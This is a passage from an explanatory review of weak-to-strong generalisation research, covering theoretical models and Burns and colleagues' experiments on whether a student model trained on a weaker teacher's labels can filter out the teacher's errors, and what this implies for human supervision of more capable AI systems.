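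Burns and colleagues suggested that a teacher's labels can draw out knowledge a student already has. Two theories describe how this could work in a network that changes its features.

Moniri and Hassani give the example of holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language. This requires reasoning, which is hard to learn but useful in many other tasks, and vocabulary, which is easy to learn but specific to the language. In their model, the target is the sum of an easy function and a hard one:

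f(x) = σ_e(⟨β_e, x⟩) + σ_h(⟨β_h, x⟩)

The easy part has information exponent 1 and the hard part has a higher one. The teacher and student are both two-layer networks. The teacher starts from random weights and takes one gradient step on true labels, after which its hidden layer contains the easy direction β_e but not the hard direction β_h. The student's hidden layer already contains β_h from pre-training on other tasks. One gradient step on the teacher's labels adds β_e without removing β_h.

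The student here gets the hard signal from pre-training and only the easy part from its teacher, whereas the student in Oh and colleagues' work learns the hard signal from its teacher's labels. The theorem concerns directions in the hidden layer, so it does not prove that the student predicts more accurately than the teacher. It also covers only one gradient step, and Moniri and Hassani note that too much training on the teacher's labels could make the student forget β_h.

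Awano and Suzuki assume that pre-training has achieved less, and they analyse many training steps. Their target is a reward that sums contributions from several tasks, each with its own hidden direction. The student has a separate group of neurons for each task, and pre-training has narrowed each direction to a small subspace. The teacher is a small network that specialises in one task.

The student trains on inputs that lie mostly in the target task's subspace, rather than on ordinary inputs. The teacher labels each input with an answer y, and the student trains on y·exp(y) instead of y. If the target is an even function, this transformation creates a quadratic trend that the original answers may lack. The student's updates towards the hidden direction are then proportional to its existing overlap with that direction, rather than to a higher power of the overlap, so a weak initial overlap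 is enough to start learning.

Awano and Suzuki simulated two tasks in 1,024 dimensions. Each task's subspace had 128 dimensions, and the two hidden directions had an overlap of 0.3. After 10,000 examples, the target task's neurons with a favourable start had an overlap of about 0.95 with their direction, and the other task's neurons still had an overlap of about 1 with theirs. They also trained the same student on untransformed true labels for the target task, with inputs from all 1,024 dimensions. After 20 million examples, the target neurons had not finished learning, and the other task's neurons had moved to an overlap of about 0.8 with the target task's direction, losing much of what they had learned.

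That comparison changes both the inputs and the treatment of the labels, so it does not show that a weak teacher's labels are better than true ones. The theorem also does not show that the student outperforms its teacher on the target task, because its bound on the student's error is never smaller than the teacher's error. The student does better overall because it keeps its knowledge of the other tasks, which the teacher never had.

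Even this advantage depends on leaving the output layer untrained, as the proof does. Awano and Suzuki point out that fitting the output weights to the teacher's answers would push the weights for the other tasks towards zero, since the answers contain no information about those tasks.

### Fixed features and a start at zero

Most of the proofs without pre-training assume that the student's features are fixed, that it minimises squared error, and that its predictions start at zero. Training only a linear output layer on a frozen language model can come close to these conditions. Burns and colleagues did this with models from the GPT-4 family and found much the same trends as when they trained all the weights, though accuracy was lower.

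Training all the weights also changes the features in a way that these proofs cannot describe. On a set of language tasks, a linear classifier trained on true labels averaged 72% accuracy with frozen features, while fine-tuning the whole model on true labels reached 82%. Burns and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the weaker teacher's labels, froze it, and trained a new linear classifier on true labels. This classifier reached 78%, closing 60% of the gap, so training on the teacher's imperfect labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the student's activations.

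On many of the seven tasks examined, prompting the largest students with five correctly answered examples was also competitive with fine-tuning them on true labels. A student that can already nearly do a task needs much less from its teacher than one that starts from the zero function, and the quadratic limit on gains need not apply. Burns and colleagues caution that many of these tasks may have appeared in the pre-training text in some form.

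A relation between losses such as L_S ≈ L_T² does not predict accuracy or PGR in most of the OpenAI experiments, which used cross-entropy and measured accuracy. Wu and Sahai show that a student's accuracy can approach 100% while its squared error remains large.

Rewarding the student's confidence helped most on the language tasks, but it takes training even further from the theory, because the student's own predictions then affect what it learns. In a few cases, the student matched the true labels more often than the teacher's labels it had trained on. The ridge and early-stopping theorems describe students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels. Li and Cai note that full fine-tuning breaks this linearity, as does choosing new training settings for each set of labels.

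### Early stopping and the number of labels

The early-stopping theory assumes that the student learns the target quickly and the teacher's errors slowly. Burns and colleagues' experiments fit this assumption when the student is much larger than the teacher. In reward modelling, the student's accuracy often rose at first, then started to fall well before the student had trained on every example once. Memorising repeated examples cannot explain this decline, so the student must have been learning regularities in the teacher's mistakes that carried over to new inputs.

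When the two models were closer in size, accuracy usually kept rising throughout training. Stopping training when accuracy on the true labels peaked raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks.

The proofs fit less well with another finding, that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors even without early stopping. In the random feature proofs, extra width stops mattering once the student is wide enough, so the steady improvement with size in language models probably has another cause, such as better pre-trained features. Burns and colleagues suggest that one pre-trained model's errors may be hard for another to fit from limited data.

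Burns and colleagues also tried restraining the student by limiting the change in each layer to a low-rank update, which leaves far fewer parameters to train, but found no improvement. They suspect that regularisation would matter more for a student that could easily fit its teacher's labels.

The theories of limited data predict that the student's gain disappears if it receives too many labels. According to Zeinalpour and Najafi, Busbridge and colleagues (2025) found this in a large study of scaling laws for distillation, which trains one language model on another's outputs. Beyond a certain number of teacher-labelled examples, the student overfitted to its teacher and its advantage shrank towards zero, even when it had much more capacity than the teacher.

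This agrees with the upper end of the range that Zeinalpour and Najafi derive for linear models, but it does not identify the mechanism. An early-stopped student with a fixed number of passes through its data would show the same pattern, because more examples also mean more training steps. An experiment would have to vary the number of distinct examples and the number of steps separately to tell the explanations apart.

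### Errors that are easy or hard to imitate

Burns and colleagues provide more direct evidence from experiments in which they controlled the teacher's errors. They trained linear classifiers on a GPT-4-family model's activations for a set of science questions. The teacher could use only some of the activations and the student could use more, so the student could reproduce its teacher exactly. The student gained almost nothing over the teacher. It agreed with the teacher much more often than the teacher was correct, so it had copied many of the teacher's mistakes.

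The researchers then replaced the teacher's labels with true labels and randomly flipped enough of them to match the teacher's accuracy. A student trained on these labels was much more accurate than the labels. When the researchers instead added random flips to the teacher's original labels, the student was about as accurate as the original labels. It had averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as the variance theories predict.

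A related experiment flipped the labels of chosen groups of inputs while keeping the overall error rate fixed. The results varied widely depending on which labels were wrong. When the errors were on the longest inputs, the student learned the pattern quickly and its accuracy soon fell, whereas with random errors its accuracy often improved for longer. A teacher's accuracy is therefore not enough to predict its student's.

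Li and Cai's November 2026 analysis of linear students shows that a student inherits only the teacher errors that its training does not filter out. In one example, two groups of teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other, depending on whether the teachers' largest errors lie in directions the student can represent.

Li and Cai also cite a study of real models, *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025), as evidence that gains depend on how well teacher and student complement each other, as well as on the teacher's accuracy. The two may complement each other less when they have learned from the same material. The models in the OpenAI experiments shared a general architecture and a pre-training dataset, so a teacher and its student could easily have made some of the same mistakes.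 In the theory of Dong and colleagues, the student cannot remove the teacher's variance in features that both models share.

### Choosing the stopping time without true labels

Burns and colleagues describe choosing the stopping time with true labels as "cheating", because nobody has those labels in the situation they care about. On the language tasks, stopping according to the teacher's labels instead gave a PGR about 10 percentage points lower. Agreement with the teacher is a poor stopping criterion because it can keep rising while the student copies the teacher's mistakes.

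Rewarding confidence made it matter less when training stopped. For students much larger than their teachers, choosing the stopping time with true labels instead of weak ones helped by about 5 points, down from about 15.

Li and Cai prove that, for linear students in general, unlabelled data cannot determine whether the student outperforms its teacher, just as it cannot determine the weight ξ in Dang and colleagues' method. For example, let u and v be independent variables with mean zero and variance one. If the teacher predicts u + 0.5v and the student can use only u, the student learns u.

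| True function | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| u | 0.25 | 0 |
| u + v | 0.25 | 1 |

The inputs and both models' predictions are the same in the two rows, so no amount of unlabelled data can show whether the student has removed a mistake or lost part of the truth.

However, even a few true labels can help considerably. In Li and Cai's setting, choosing how to weight m teachers depends on at most m − 1 unknown quantities, regardless of how many features the student has. Comparing a few stopping times also requires only a modest test set.

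People may be able to supply true labels only for easy inputs. In the random feature models, the student learns the simpler parts of a target first, so a stopping time that looks best on easy inputs could come before the student has learned what the hard ones require.

### Would a student filter out human errors?

The proofs bear on how people could supervise more capable AI systems only if human mistakes resemble the errors that these students remove.

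Some errors by human raters are probably close to random label noise. When a tired rater clicks the wrong button, for example, the error has little to do with the content of the reply. A student with enough examples can average out such errors.

Shared misconceptions differ from random noise because people with the same false belief will mislabel similar inputs in the same way. Habits such as preferring longer answers also differ from random noise, because they are easy to learn from the labels. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that random noise is a poor model of human supervision.

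They also see a risk that did not arise in their own experiments, because their students had not been trained specifically to predict what smaller models would say. Future models trained on human writing are likely to be very good at predicting what people think, so they might learn what a human rater would say more easily than what is true.

In the early-stopping theory, the outcome depends on whether the student learns the truth or the human errors faster. Pre-training on human text may speed up both. If it puts the truth in directions the student learns quickly and leaves the errors in slow ones, early stopping can help. If the student learns the errors first, the situation resembles the reversed two-direction example, in which the student never did better than its teacher. Neither the proofs nor the experiments with model teachers establish which case applies when the teachers are people.

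Pre-training may also have made the language results too optimistic. The students were trained on text by people who could already do the tasks, and a model that surpasses human experts would have no such text to learn from. Burns and colleagues' image experiment partly avoids this problem, because the DINO students were pre-trained without class labels. The larger student recovered 42% of the gap, and a smaller one based on ResNet-50 recovered about 58%. A weak teacher can therefore still bring out knowledge that a model has never seen in the form of answers. However, the teacher was again a machine, AlexNet, so the experiment doesn't test how students respond to human mistakes.

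People may also be able to label easy problems correctly but have no useful labels for hard ones. Burns and colleagues tested this with true labels on chess puzzles. They trained models on up to 50,000 puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they set between 800 and 1,300, and tested them on puzzles rated 2,000 or more. The models improved on average and often did better on puzzles rated as high as 1,500. On the hardest puzzles they did no better than without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. In Oh and colleagues' model, a student learns the hard signal only from inputs that also contain the easy one, and easy puzzles may contain too little of what the hard ones require.

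Results on language tasks were more encouraging. When GPT-4 ranked the questions by difficulty and models trained only on the easiest 30% or 50%, with true labels, large models often did well on the harder ones. But GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, even though some of them were easier for small models, so its ranking may not match what people find difficult. Burns and colleagues proposed a more direct test, having schoolchildren of about eight or nine label the data for a strong model.
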